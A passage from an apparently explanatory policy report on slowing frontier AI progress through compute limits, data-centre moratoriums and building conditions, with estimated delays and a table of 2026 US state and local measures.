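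The group has also estimated the effects of broader measures. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes the last one in the table.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research |
| Waiting 60–90 days | 2 months to full automation of AI research |
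| Limiting capability research to 15% of compute from January 2027 | About a year to very rapid, AI-driven progress |

All four estimates come from one group's modelling and are very uncertain, but the ranking makes sense because the last measure affects every experiment and training run, while the first affects only one run.

A limit on new data centres would also affect everything a developer does, but it would take longer to work. In an example from Larsen and Dean, a developer uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research, so capping that share at 15 percent would cut the research by about three-quarters at once. A construction freeze would leave the developer's existing chips in place. If its compute would otherwise have tripled every year, it would have a quarter of what it had planned after about 15 months without new capacity. Those 15 months would start only after the sites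 already under construction had opened.

Developers could also protect their research by serving fewer customers. MacCarthy and Klaus instead expect slower building to make training expensive and push companies towards serving customers, who bring in revenue. Competition for the best model makes that shift doubtful, at least while investors are willing to cover losses.

Another common objection is that capacity would build up under restrictions and cause a sudden jump when they ended. This is a bigger problem for limits on use than for limits on building. If a government lifted the 15 percent cap, the developer in the example could more than quadruple its research compute almost overnight by taking chips back from customers. After a construction freeze, companies would still need a year or two to build, and they would be unlikely to have stockpiled many chips because idle chips are costly.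 Unused ideas could still pile up, as gw suggests happened before OpenAI's rapid pretraining gains in 2026. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) prefers adjusting the speed of development to halting it, partly because a country that halts might have to resume from a worse position.

Companies could also build abroad, though few other regions could take on many projects quickly. A more serious objection to a long delay is that China might catch up. Parrack (2026) replies in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has about nine times China's AI compute, which is enough of a lead to slow down. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) add in *How to pace the US frontier* that slower American progress would leave Chinese developers with less to copy or steal. Parrack's argument supports limits on research better than limits on building, because a long construction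 freeze would shrink the compute lead that the argument relies on.

### Moratoriums

Most American moratoriums respond to complaints about electricity, water and noise rather than to fears about AI itself. In July 2026 New York became the first state to pause large data-centre projects. Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) reports that 14 state legislatures had considered restrictions by then. By August, in most states at least one city or county had moved to pause construction, according to Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026).

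On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures and went against data centres in all but one. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that 21 of the measures were in Ohio, where 71 percent of people in an October poll favoured a temporary ban.

| Place | Terms | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York State | One-year pause on projects above 50 MW while officials study their effects | In force since 14 July |
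| Maine | Statewide moratorium | Legislature approved it; governor vetoed it |
| Woodford County, Kentucky | Permanent ban | Adopted in September |
| Four Ohio communities, including Defiance | Ban on data centres above 25 MW | Voters approved |
| Five Ohio communities, including Piqua | Ban on all data centres | Voters approved |
| United States | Ban on new AI data centres until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI's dangers | Bills introduced in both houses |

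Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the national bills. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium on buildup* (2026) lists Jim McGovern and Chellie Pingree, two senior House Democrats, as supporters. The Republican senator Josh Hawley has also called for a national moratorium. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, and his administration promotes data-centre construction.

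State action is likely to have more effect soon, though little of it before 2028. In *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) expect 33.8 gigawatts of capacity to open in 20 leading states in 2027, about three-quarters of which is already under construction. They expect another 62.2 gigawatts nationwide in 2028, most of it not yet under construction. Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*, says the elections do not mean the end of the boom.

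If 41 percent of the 2028 additions were delayed by a year, about 25 gigawatts would move to 2029. Builders would still add about 37 gigawatts in 2028, slightly more than the 2027 figure for the 20 states. The loss of computing would probably be smaller, because some projects would move to other states and a shortage of chips might have left some buildings empty anyway.

Barkin and colleagues consider a long freeze on Texas permits the biggest single risk to American data-centre construction. The state's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, called during the campaign for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. But Chen and colleagues say Texas is also one of the places best able to absorb new data centres. A freeze there could push projects towards grids under more strain.

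A freeze on new data centres can take effect slowly. After Ireland's grid operator stopped accepting new ones around Dublin, data centres' share of the country's electricity use still rose from 18 percent in 2022 to 22 percent in 2024, as existing sites used more of the power they had already contracted for.

### Conditions on building

In December 2025 Ireland's energy regulator replaced the freeze with conditions. New data centres must provide generation or storage to match their demand and, after a six-year transition, cover 80 percent of their yearly consumption with new Irish renewable power. In the United States, Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal have proposed the GRID Act. It would require data centres to have their own power source and disclose their utility use, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). New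 York combined its pause with plans to make developers contribute to grid upgrades. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026) reports that a bill with stricter rules was on its way to the governor in December.

Developers could easily afford to pay their full grid costs. Even the expensive upgrades in the example above, at $400 million a year, would add about 3 percent to the $12.1 billion a year that a gigawatt of capacity has to earn. A year's delay after the chips have been bought would cost more than $8 billion. Charging developers for upgrades protects other customers and hardly slows construction, so it is a better answer to high bills than a moratorium. A temporary pause can still be useful if regulators need time to write the rules before many projects are approved.

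Requiring developers to add new power supply would slow construction more. A developer that chose gas could wait years for turbines and would add to local pollution. Solar panels and batteries are quicker to install, but at 27 cents per kilowatt-hour they would add about $2.2 billion a year, or 18 percent, to the cost of a gigawatt of data-centre capacity. The requirement would help most on grids like PJM, where new demand raises the price of existing supply, and much less on grids with power to spare.

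None of these conditions would give safety researchers much more time, because the companies training the most capable models can afford to meet them. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would block even a site that paid all its grid costs and supplied its own clean power, but those companies could keep training more capable models on the chips they already have.
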